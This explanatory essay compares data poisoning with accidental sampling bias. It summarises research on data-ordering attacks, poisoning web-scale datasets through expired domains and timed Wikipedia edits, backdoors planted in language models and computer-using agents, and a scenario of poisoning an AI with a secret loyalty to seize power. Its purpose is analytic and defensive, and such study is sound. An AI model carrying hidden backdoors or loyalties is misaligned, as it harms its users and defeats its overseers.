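The lender's model wouldn't always need a correction for sampling bias. It counts each region separately, so having too many records from one region doesn't affect its prediction for another. But selection can also depend on the outcome. If 300 loans in a region were repaid and 700 defaulted, but a branch filed every repayment and only one default in ten, the file would have 300 repayments and 70 defaults. The model would then predict "repaid", although every recorded label is true. Counting each recorded default ten times restores the total of 700 and corrects the prediction.

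A person or program may also select examples deliberately without poisoning anything. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label, usually to save effort, and this biases the sample. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) describes a version that makes each choice with a known probability, so it can calculate the exact weights needed to correct the bias.

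Diochnos's first test covers this case because it concerns selection by an adversary. It also distinguishes the lender's missing ledgers from poisoning, even though an attacker could create the same gap by deleting the records.

### When weighting fails

Inverse weighting works only if every kind of case has some chance of selection. Cases from the region with undigitised ledgers had no chance, so the lender would have to divide by zero to calculate their weight, and it has no records from there to weight anyway.

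The problem resembles the one in Kearns and Li's proof. The lender has the same 9,000 records from the other nine regions whether everyone in the missing region repays or everyone defaults. Any method that predicts correctly in one situation will be wrong about 10% of applicants in the other. The lender can make a sensible guess if it knows that the missing region resembles another one, but it has to learn that from outside the file.

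Weighting can also fail when the lender doesn't know the selection rule. The lender may know that the file includes 80% of one group and 20% of the other, but not whether, within each group, borrowers who repaid were more likely to be recorded. If they were, the corrected rate of 60% would be wrong. Cortes and colleagues analyse how errors in estimated weights reduce the trained model's accuracy.

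A recent example comes from *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), which studies whether language models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. Keeping only the problems that a model answered correctly creates a selected sample. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each problem's chance of selection from the number of reasoning steps they could alter, and weighted the problems accordingly. The measured rate of faithful reasoning was 50.7% over all problems, while the weighted estimate from the selected problems was 56.4%. Weighting removed only 23% of the gap between the selected problems' unweighted rate and the rate over all problems. A more flexible estimate of the selection rule removed 34%. The remaining gap suggests that selection depended on something besides the number of alterable steps.

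Even correct weights make an estimate less stable, because a few cases may have a large effect on it. The study of reasoning measures this with the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². For the lender's 1,000 borrowers with weights of 0.625 and 2.5, it is 640. If the sample had 990 people from one group and 10 from the other, the weights would be about 0.505 and 50, and the effective sample size would fall to about 40. The survey of importance weighting also reports that errors can become very large when selection bias is strong. Large weights are also a security problem, because a poisoner's false record with a weight of 50 would have 50 times the influence it would have unweighted.

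### Why more data cures random noise but not bias

Random errors tend to cancel out as records accumulate, which is why the lender could make up for randomly flipped labels by collecting more records. Collecting more records with the same selection bias makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. If 80% of the records keep coming from the group that usually repays, the unweighted repayment rate stays near 78%. The typical random error is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 records and about 0.13 points with 100,000, but the estimate is still 18 points too high.

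Whether collecting more data stops a poisoning attack depends on whether the attacker can corrupt a fixed number of records or a fixed share of them. If the lender doubles its file to 20,000 records and the fraudster can still flip only 510 labels, the attack fails, because each region now has 2,000 records and reversing one takes 1,001 flips. If the fraudster can corrupt 5.1% of whatever the lender collects, that now allows 1,020 flips, and the attack still works.

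The lender needs different data to correct a biased sample. According to *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018), the chance that a case enters a very large dataset is typically unknown. Statisticians therefore need outside information from a census or from a probability sample, in which they know each case's chance of selection. The lender could pick 100 loans at random from the missing region's paper ledgers and type them in. If 70% of the region's borrowers had defaulted, most of those 100 records would almost certainly be defaults. Another 100,000 records from the other nine regions would give the lender no information about the missing region's default rate.

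## The view that only the effect on the model matters

A data scientist repairing a bad model may see no reason to ask whether the flaws in its training data are deliberate or accidental, because the same records affect training in the same way regardless of intent. On this view, data poisoning, sampling bias and careless record-keeping are all data-quality problems that differ only in how much they harm the model's predictions. Breaches and leaks don't count as data-quality problems, because copying a file doesn't change the model.

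### The argument from identical datasets

Let A be a training procedure that turns a dataset D and some random choices r into a model. Many algorithms use random choices to set the starting parameters and to shuffle the examples. If an attack and an accident produce the same dataset, and the random choices are also the same, then

A(D from attack, r) = A(D from accident, r)

The two models make the same prediction for every applicant, so they do the same harm. The models may differ slightly if they are trained with different random choices, but so may two models trained on the same file.

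The lender's counting rule makes no random choices, so it makes the same predictions whether a fraudster or faulty software got the same 510 labels wrong, and whether an attacker deleted a region's records or a branch never digitised them. The argument also applies to backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that without assumptions about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a planted backdoor from a naturally occurring feature.

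The argument doesn't show that accidents often produce the files an attacker would choose. But some attacks use only genuine records, which makes them look much more like accidents.

### Poisoning with genuine records

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, studied an attacker who can choose which genuine, correctly labelled records enter a training set but can't change them. They called this adversarial sampling. They reasoned that an attacker might be unable to invent loan applications, but somebody inside the system could include some and ignore others.

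They tested the attack on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. Some of their models had to satisfy a fairness constraint called equalised odds. Among people with the same true outcome, such a model should make errors equally often for Black and white defendants. The fairness gap measures how far it falls short:

gap = max over y of |P(error | group 0, true label y) − P(error | group 1, true label y)|

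The attacker could add records from a separate pool, equal in number to 10% of the clean training set. At each step, the attack algorithm chose the record that most increased a combination of the model's loss and its fairness gap, then updated a stand-in for the model.

Without an attack, a model that had to keep its fairness gap below 0.01 on its training data had a gap of 0.06 on test data, while a model with no fairness constraint had a gap of 0.21. Adversarial sampling raised the constrained model's gap to 0.37, making it less fair than the unconstrained model. Adding randomly chosen records raised the gap only to 0.11. An attacker who could also flip labels raised the gap to 0.39, barely more than adversarial sampling alone.

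Most of the chosen records came from the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common label. The fairness constraint gives a small group as much importance as a large one, so a few unusual records there can have a large effect. Equalising the error rates then lowers the model's accuracy on the majority. When the added records equalled 20% of the clean set, the constrained models were hardly more accurate than a rule that always predicts the most common label.

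The set-up favoured the attacker because Chang and colleagues removed "hard" examples, which models tend to get wrong, from the clean training data and the test data, but included them in the attacker's pool. The attacker could therefore add kinds of records that were rare in the test data. This advantage doesn't explain the whole effect, since hard examples chosen at random raised the gap only to 0.13.

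In this attack, poisoning takes the form of sampling bias. Chang and colleagues even describe ordinary under-representation as a special case of adversarial sampling.

*Adversarial Bias* proves a later result about an attacker with more freedom. The proof is for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each detail about a person as separate evidence for the label.

*Adversarial Bias* (2025) proves that such a classifier becomes maximally unfair once the attacker has added enough invented records, each with a label that matches the person's group. Because the attacker invents these records, the attack resembles sampling bias less than adversarial sampling does.

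### Changing only the order

An attacker can also leave the records unchanged and alter the order in which the algorithm processes them. Order doesn't affect the lender's rule, which only counts, but it can affect most neural networks because they learn in steps. In stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on that batch, and moves on to the next. An epoch is one full pass through the data.

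Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, explain why the order matters. If θ₁ stands for the starting parameters, Lⱼ for the loss on batch j and α for the size of each step, the parameters after N batches are approximately

θ₁ − α Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + α² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁)

Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, because it combines each batch with the ones before it. Developers normally shuffle their data, so they favour no particular order, but an attacker can look for an order that pushes the parameters in a harmful direction.

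The attacker in this study controlled something between the stored data and the model, such as the disk or the software that draws random samples, and didn't need access to the model itself. During the first epoch, the attacker trained a smaller stand-in model on the same batches, then used its losses to rank and reorder the examples.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the model reached 90.5% accuracy with ordinary training. Reordering whole batches reduced this to between 78% and 80%, and rearranging individual examples reduced it to between 26% and 31%. The latter range comes from the first epoch, when the attacker was still gathering data, and in almost all later epochs the models did little better than guessing.

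Reordering whole batches had a less consistent effect. It hardly changed the accuracy of a model that classified news articles. It also did little on CIFAR-10 when the attacker worked with newly sampled data in each epoch, leaving accuracy between 89% and 90%.

In another test, the attacker interfered only in the tenth epoch. The worst order put only one class in each batch, and the damage lasted more than 90 epochs. A developer who stored the photographs by class and forgot to shuffle them could produce such batches by accident.

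Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors, but reordering the data was not enough for this. They searched for genuine images that would change the parameters in nearly the same way as images containing the trigger, and they repeated some examples and left others out. With access to the model, they made it give the attacker's chosen label to 91% of test images with a flag-like trigger, compared with almost 100% when they put the trigger in the training images. Without access to the model, their best result was 68%.

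Reordering alone isn't data poisoning in the usual sense, because the attacker doesn't add, alter, remove or select any examples. Anyone who classifies incidents by their effect on the model would still group it with data poisoning. For models that learn in steps, the attack also means that two datasets count as identical only if their examples arrive in the same order.

Later research found a smaller effect from a more limited version of the attack. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, chose 100 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset and placed them first, in a harmful order. After five epochs the model's accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% after ordinary training. They ran each condition only once, so chance may account for some of the difference. Adding 200 synthetic images reduced accuracy much further, to about 86–88% in most conditions, even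 though the learner shuffled the data.

The order of training data can also determine whether conventional poisoning works. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in fine-tuning (further training) a version of the language model Llama 3.1. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant the unwanted behaviour when they came at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not when they came at the end. Enough clean training afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero.

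*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) reported only two known attacks that exploited randomness in training, one of which was batch reordering. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines the random-number generators in popular machine-learning software. It identifies insecure choices, such as starting a generator from a fixed piece of text or the system time, and introduces RNGGuard, a tool that replaces insecure random functions while a program runs.

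### Searching for the worst realistic error

Researchers who study data quality have also adopted attackers' methods. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVAGE, a program that searches for the realistic data errors that would harm a model most.

They argue that tests with random errors are too easy because real errors tend to follow patterns. In 398 public census tables, they used the other information in each row to predict which values were missing. For 91% of the columns with missing values, the predictions scored above 0.9 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect.

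A SAVAGE user chooses a type of error, such as missing values, wrong labels or selection bias, and can limit how many records it affects. The program looks for the group of people whose records would do the most damage if they contained that error. It starts with groups defined by one attribute, such as age, and adjusts details such as how often the error occurs. For each candidate, it corrupts the training data, runs the whole pipeline from data cleaning to training, and measures the model's performance. It keeps the most damaging candidates, adds another attribute to each, and continues until the results stop getting worse or it reaches a set limit.

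Zhu and colleagues give an example of a pattern that would suit the lender, in which repayment information is missing for 95% of rejected minority applicants and for no one else.

In their experiments, patterned errors in about 5% of the data severely damaged performance and did far more harm than random or hand-designed errors. The lender's 510 wrong labels likewise did harm only when concentrated in one region.

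SAVAGE and the attacker in Chang and colleagues' study both search for the corruption that does the most harm within certain limits, but the limits differ. Zhu and colleagues point out that poisoners typically try to avoid detection and don't need their changes to resemble realistic errors, whereas SAVAGE searches only among errors that its user finds plausible. SAVAGE's results show how bad an accident could be, but not how likely it is.

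### Bias in guidance on malicious data

Official guidance sometimes groups deliberate and accidental problems together too. In its 2025 guidance, the NSA lists five risks under "maliciously modified data". Two are deliberate acts, namely attacks on machine learning and the insertion of false information. The other three are statistical bias (including sampling bias), unintended duplicates, and missing or faulty descriptions of a dataset.

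NSA acknowledges that some of these errors are unintentional, but includes them because they can also affect a system's security and performance. Some of the recommended checks, such as regular audits of the training data, can find problems whether or not they were intentional. The grouping doesn't mean that NSA considers the cause irrelevant, since it discusses data drift, a gradual change in the data a model meets in use, separately and says that distinguishing drift from poisoning is "crucial".

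### What happens after a correction

The argument from identical datasets applies only to one file and one round of training. If the problem was an attack rather than an accident, the attacker can respond when the lender corrects it and retrains.

Suppose a lender's branch files all 300 repayments in its region but only 70 of the 700 defaults, and the region's loans turn out the same way every year. A faulty filing system might have lost the other 630 defaults, or a bribed clerk might have thrown the same records away. Either way, the lender trains its model on the same 370 genuine records, and the model wrongly predicts that loans in the region will be repaid.

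The lender discovers the gap after losing money in the region and corrects it with inverse weighting, counting each recorded default ten times when it retrains the model. If the filing system caused the gap, it loses nine in ten defaults again the next year. The 70 that remain count as 700, and the model correctly predicts "defaulted".

A clerk who finds out about the correction can defeat it by filing only 20 defaults. These count as 200, fewer than the 300 repayments, so the model still predicts "repaid".

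| Cause | Defaults filed in year one | Prediction in year one | Defaults filed in year two | Weighted defaults in year two | Prediction in year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty filing system | 70 | "Repaid" (wrong) | 70 | 700 | "Defaulted" (right) |
| Bribed clerk | 70 | "Repaid" (wrong) | 20 | 200 | "Repaid" (wrong) |

Any number of defaults below 30 would have worked for the clerk. If the lender responded by increasing the weight, the clerk could file even fewer defaults. If the clerk filed none, no weight would help.

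Chang and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker can gain a lot by planning for a correction. Developers use fairness constraints partly to counteract bias in training data. When the constraint required exactly equal error rates on the training data, an attacker who ignored it raised the gap in error rates on test data from 0.07 to 0.27. An attacker who planned for it raised the gap to 0.53 with the same number of records. The advantage was smaller under the 0.01 limit, where the gaps were 0.30 and 0.37. Unlike the clerk, who learned of the lender's correction between rounds, these attackers knew about the constraint from the start.

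Some attackers may be able to adapt during a single round of training. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) allows for an attacker who can see the model's parameters at every step and change objectives accordingly. The analysis assumes a fixed order of examples, so it doesn't cover reordering attacks.

Adapting also differs from choosing which examples to corrupt. Under noise, chance determines which examples the adversary can change, but Diochnos still allows the adversary to use the history of earlier examples.

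Accidents can also change between rounds. The branch might replace its filing system with one that loses repayments instead. But a new fault would defeat the lender's correction only by coincidence, while the clerk is trying to defeat it. To do that, the clerk has to keep access to the records and find out what the lender has changed. A fraudster who corrupted the file once and never returned would threaten the next round no more than an accident would.

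A defender of the effect-only view could reply that each year's model still depends only on that year's records. But the lender has to choose its correction before seeing the next year's records, and a correction based on last year's errors is much less reliable if somebody is trying to evade it.

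## Why the poisoner's gain depends on the defender's training

A poisoner gains only if the defender, the organisation that collects the data and trains the model, uses the poisoned data in training. Even the clerk who defeated the lender's correction had to wait for the lender to train its model. A thief who copies a file can sell it that evening, or after obtaining the key if it is encrypted.

### Four steps between the poison and the gain

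For ordinary poisoning to pay, the defender has to collect the attacker's records, keep them through cleaning, train a model that learns the intended behaviour from them, and use that model where the behaviour is worth something to the attacker. The expected gain is

P(collected) × P(kept | collected) × P(learned | kept) × P(used | learned) × V − C

The vertical bar means "given that", V is the value of success to the attacker, and C is the cost of trying, whether or not the attack works.

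Suppose, for illustration, that the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.02, so an attack that would bring in $1 million if it worked has an expected return of $20,000 and is worth trying only if it costs less than that. If better cleaning halved the second probability, the expected return would fall to $10,000. If the lender never deployed the model, the return would be zero, even if the model had learned the false records thoroughly.

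Some backdoors also require the trigger to appear in an input after deployment. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, uses a separate class, "training-only attacks", for attacks that need no such change to later inputs. The fraudster's false loans belong to this class, since accomplices can apply for credit as themselves.

### One optimisation problem inside another

The formula treats learning as a matter of chance, but an attacker who knows how the defender trains can often calculate the result. Let D be the genuine records, P the records the attacker adds, and B the corruption budget. The attacker's problem has two levels:

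choose P, with at most B records, to maximise G(f*(P))

where f*(P) = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(x), y), summed over D and P together

In the first line, G is the attacker's gain from the trained model. The second line is the training problem that Barreno and colleagues wrote down in 2006, with the attacker's records added to the sum. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because the attacker can't calculate the gain from any choice of P without first solving the defender's training problem for that P.

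Counting is enough to solve the inner problem for the lender's model. In the region with 600 defaults and 400 repayments, G jumps at the 201st invented repayment, and further invented repayments don't increase it. For a neural network, evaluating a single choice of P could take a whole training run, so attackers tend to use approximations or a smaller stand-in model, like the one Shumailov and colleagues used to reorder training data.

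The attacker also has to guess what the inner problem will be. Suppose the fraudster inserts 201 false loans, and the lender then decides to approve applicants only from regions where at least 60% of the records show repayment. The region now shows 601 repayments in 1,201 records, or about 50%, so the lender keeps refusing its applicants. Inserting 201 loans was the best choice under the lender's old training rule, but the new rule would have required 500.

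### Getting into the training data

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the false records were already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could get them there. They studied ten datasets that are lists of web addresses, some of them on expired domains like those the NSA warned about. Buying enough of these domains to control at least 0.01% of a dataset's images often cost no more than $60 a year. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but new ones could be too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time.

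An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six domains from each list and recorded the requests, without serving any pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none. In the one dataset for which they had the original pictures, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

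Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. The program visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to be copied before anyone removed it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Their estimates for 35 other languages ran as high as 25.3%. They made no edits to test this, and they expected blocked accounts and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

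Curators have closed part of the first gap. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match if a picture changes, and the most popular downloading program can check them. Three large datasets that appeared after the study's first release still had no hashes. Checking can also reject harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in a random order, or waiting to finalize the snapshot so that trusted editors could first remove vandalism. Wikimedia staff acknowledged the weakness.

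An attacker who doesn't know which pages a developer will collect can try many of them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a false comment under a web page would end up in a training set. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with test messages in their stored copies. In 71.9% of cases the message was still there after software had extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters that an open dataset uses. Multiplying the three gives

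0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about one page in 750. This covers the first two factors of the gain formula, collection and keeping. Advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, had no chance at all, because their content is missing from the text that such crawls produce.

At that rate, a poisoner would have to try about 186,000 pages, of which some 6,300 would have comments, to get 250 into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But they didn't post on live sites, so their estimate leaves out any bot defences that aren't visible in a saved page. Other developers may also filter more strictly.

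### How many documents it takes

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published in October 2025. They trained language models from scratch at sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models need more text, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination three times.

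The poisoned documents taught the model a backdoor that made it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training. A hundred documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 or 500 did at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

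The lender's case was different. Doubling the file defeated a fraudster who could flip only 510 labels, because the flipped labels had to outnumber genuine records from the same region. A rare trigger phrase is more like an eleventh region with no genuine records, so the poisoned documents have nothing to outnumber, however much clean text the developer adds elsewhere. The researchers also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

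The experiments began with the poisoned documents already in the training set, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get them there. They also didn't establish whether 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour or a model larger than 13 billion parameters. The comparison with web comments is loose too, because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), while the messages that Graf and colleagues tested averaged fewer than 40 words. Adding 250 comments to a training set may therefore have much less effect than adding 250 of these documents.

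The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor they had planted, which switched the model from English to German.

### Whether the poison survives later training

Two studies from 2026 tested how much of poisoning's effect survives further training, with opposite results for model size. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text poisoned to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and measured how often each preferred the favoured company on new questions. Before fine-tuning, poison that made up 0.1% of the training text raised that rate by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After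 fine-tuning, 7.4 points (about 40% of the effect) remained in the smallest model and 2.6 points (about 14%) in the largest.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of a backdoor after clean training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made an agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. They put all the poison in the first phase of training, then trained the models in three clean stages: on example conversations, on people's preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

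Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the attack as a success if any attempt contained the command. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest agent, which had 4 billion parameters, and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare trigger placed in other text that the agent read, the rate for the largest agent was 10.5%. The success rate also depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. A second style reached only 3.2% with the natural trigger and 0% with the rare one.

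The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. A preference for Boeing can affect any answer about aircraft, so ordinary fine-tuning has many chances to shift it. Clean training data don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them may do little to remove the backdoor. But the studies also used different models and training methods, and neither isolated the cause.

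At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' training set contained roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. When they reduced this to 2,500, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger. The exact figures are unreliable, because that result comes from a single run and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%. Still, they suggest that planting a lasting harmful action takes far more than the 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study as evidence that poison survives later training, but its researchers state that they did not assess this.

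### The advantage of moving second

A poisoner has to commit to the false records before the defender trains on them. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines what this means for people who poison data to protect their privacy. Programs such as Fawkes, which had over 500,000 downloads, and LowKey make small changes to photographs before people post them. If a company trains a face-recognition system on the altered photographs, the system is supposed to fail to recognise the same people in unaltered ones. In security terms, the person posting the photographs is the attacker and the company is the defender, even though the company threatens that person's privacy.

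Such changes can work very well in a single round. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports a test in which altered photographs reduced a model's accuracy on the protected people to 8%. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues object that such a test covers only one moment. Once a company has copied a photograph, the photograph's owner can no longer change the copy, but the company can choose its training method at any later time.

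Researchers showed that a company can use this advantage in two ways. It can wait for better face-recognition models. The protective program Fawkes appeared in July 2020 and was ineffective against a model published in March 2021, whose designers hadn't needed to know anything about Fawkes. The company can also adapt immediately, because the protective programs are public. The researchers ran the programs on photographs of celebrities and trained a model to treat the altered and unaltered versions of each face alike. That model recognised other people despite the alterations to their photographs. A company could also detect altered photographs with nearly perfect accuracy.

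New versions of the programs don't restore the protection. A company that can't yet defeat the latest version can ignore recent photographs and train on older ones, which still work because a face changes slowly, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues don't expect an arms race. To protect someone, an alteration would have to defeat every method that anyone invents for as long as the person's face remains recognisable.

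Evasion reverses the order of moves. The defender has already finished training the model, and the attacker can test one disguised input after another on it.

The lender benefits less from acting after the poisoner than a face-recognition company does, because old loan records become less useful as the economy changes. The lender has to keep accepting new records, and the bribed clerk could use these to respond to last year's correction.

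The defender, who moves second, must also have a reason to look for poisoning. The 250-document study justified its publication partly on the grounds that defenders can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has committed to an attack. But Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so a developer who relied on those tests would have had no reason to change the training method.

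### Automatic acceptance and insiders

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from users' messages without anyone deciding to accept them. Data also enters much larger training sets by default. Two of the older face datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each checked them, and for one dataset the user had to run the check separately. In such cases the poisoner's gain still depends on the defender training on the data, but not on anyone deciding to accept it. With the invented numbers above, raising the first two probabilities to 1 increases the product from 0.02 to 0.1, so the attack becomes worth five times as much before costs.

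An insider can achieve the same without relying on anyone's carelessness. Carlini and colleagues' defences depend on the honesty of the people who maintain, copy and download a dataset. A dishonest maintainer could replace a picture before computing its hash, and every later check would then confirm the false picture. The bribed clerk is in a similar position, because the lender treats the clerk's files as the original records. Filters and provenance checks offer little protection against someone who controls the reference data.

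Even so, an insider who only handles data has to wait for the last two steps. The delay would matter most if the potential gain were very large. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers an attacker who uses poisoned data to give an advanced AI system a secret loyalty, so that the system later helps the attacker seize power. The attacker would gain nothing until a developer had trained the system, failed to notice the loyalty and given the system enough influence to act on it.

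### Poisoning to keep data out of training

Some people who poison data would prefer that nobody train on it. Nightshade, a program from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter pictures before posting them, so that image generators trained on the pictures learn the wrong associations. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found in *Nightshade* that fewer than 100 such pictures could control what Stable Diffusion SDXL, a leading image generator of the time, produced for a given prompt. In one example, 50 were usually enough to make it draw a cow when asked for a car.

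Such small numbers can work because image generators learn from hundreds of millions of pictures, but relatively few of them show any one subject. In the dataset that Shan and colleagues examined, over 92% of the subjects each appeared in less than 0.04% of the picture descriptions. An attacker only has to outweigh the genuine pictures of one subject, just as the fraudster only had to outweigh the genuine records of one region. The effects also spread to related subjects, and about 250 separate attacks on the same model left it unable to produce meaningful pictures of anything.

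Nightshade's developers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive rather than to break models (MediaNama, 2024). They argue that artists have few other options, because AI companies can ignore requests not to copy a website and outsiders can't check whether they comply. Ben Zhao, one of the developers, told a University of Chicago podcast that the program would give "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

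This changes the gain formula. Let r be the probability that a developer leaves an artist's picture out, or pays for an unaltered copy, because of the risk of poison. Let W be what that outcome is worth to the artist. If the artist doesn't care about damaging the model, the expected gain is

r × W − C

An artist who values exclusion at $100 and spends $1 worth of time on a picture comes out ahead if r is above 1%. (These numbers are invented too.) For the fraudster, W is zero, because a false loan that the lender throws away is worthless. The artist can gain without any training, but the developer's fear of what training would do still determines r.

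Critics can therefore undermine the scheme by removing the reason for that fear. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a program that estimates the alteration in a picture, flags the picture if the estimate exceeds a threshold, and subtracts the alteration. It works on pictures altered by Nightshade-like programs and by Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style. If cleaning a picture this way costs almost nothing, a developer has little reason to exclude the picture or pay for it. Nightshade's developers warned that companies would probably find ways around it in the long run. But an artist who wants to raise companies' costs partly succeeds if they have to develop, run and update cleaning programs for a few years. Someone hiding from face recognition needs protection that lasts longer, because one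 effective new model can make years of altered photographs useless.

Because Nightshade targets the base model, any damage it does affects both the company and everyone who uses the model, including people who never copied anyone's work.

Poison Fountain, a protest that began in January 2026, has a broader target. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), people involved in AI development conceived it to weaken machine-learning models and draw attention to their vulnerabilities. They ask website owners to link to pages of incorrect or harmful information, so that the programs that gather training data will collect it. Some supporters regard advanced AI as a threat and argue that keeping models worse for longer leaves more time to stop it. Others compare the project to copy protection, since companies that take data without permission get a poisoned version instead of the accurate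 data that paying companies receive.

Opponents doubt that the project can work. A commenter in *Poison Fountain*, an online discussion of it, argued that many recent improvements come from reinforcement learning and better ways of running models, which false web pages wouldn't affect. Others expected developers to respond by collecting data more selectively instead of giving up. One of them welcomed that, because repeated copying makes a website more expensive to run.

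The experiments support parts of both positions. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived reinforcement learning, so later stages of training don't reliably remove what a model learned from the web. But that backdoor linked one trigger to one action. General misinformation competes with the accurate text on the same subjects, and, as Vassilev and colleagues noted, ruining a model as a whole may require poisoning a large share of its data. Developers can also use copies of the web from before the project began, much as a face-recognition company can use old photographs, but their models would then miss later events.

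The protesters can achieve some of their aims without damaging a model. If developers spend more on checking web pages, or start paying for reliable ones, the project will have raised the cost of training. The project also got publicity within days of its launch, which didn't depend on any developer training on the pages. Propaganda sites such as those of the pro-Russian Pravda network can likewise influence their readers even if no model learns from the text.

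## Whether the data can show that an attacker was at work

A poisoner has to wait for the defender to train a model, so the defender has time to inspect the data first. The defender may find records that look wrong, but it is harder to tell whether somebody planted them, because an accident can sometimes produce the same records.

Bayes' rule separates what the file can contribute from what the defender has to learn elsewhere. If D is the dataset, and an attack and an accident are the only possible explanations,

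P(attack | D) / P(accident | D) = [P(D | attack) / P(D | accident)] × [P(attack) / P(accident)]

The last factor is the odds of an attack before anyone inspects the file. The factor before it, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of this file after an attack divided by its probability after an accident. Inspecting the data can change the odds only through this ratio. If a fraudster and faulty software were equally likely to mislabel the same 510 loans, the ratio would be 1 and the file would not be evidence for either explanation.

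### Poison that stands out

Crude poisoning can push the ratio far above 1. Suppose a region normally adds about 20 loans a week to the lender's file, and most of them default. If 201 loans arrive in one afternoon, all marked "repaid" and many with the same telephone number, an accident is a poor explanation. The NSA recommends using software to check for such statistical outliers before every round of training.

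Another check compares each record with the ones most similar to it and flags it if its label differs from most of theirs. It would find all 510 of the lender's wrong labels if they were scattered at random. But if a fraudster had put them all in one region of the data, they would outnumber the correct labels there. The check would then flag the records with correct labels, and if the lender deleted those, only wrong labels would remain in that region.

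### Sudden and gradual changes

To tell an attack from data drift, a defender can also look at how the data change over time. According to NSA's 2025 guidance, changes that are "slow and gradual over time" are more likely to be drift, while changes that are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" are more likely to come from an attacker, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

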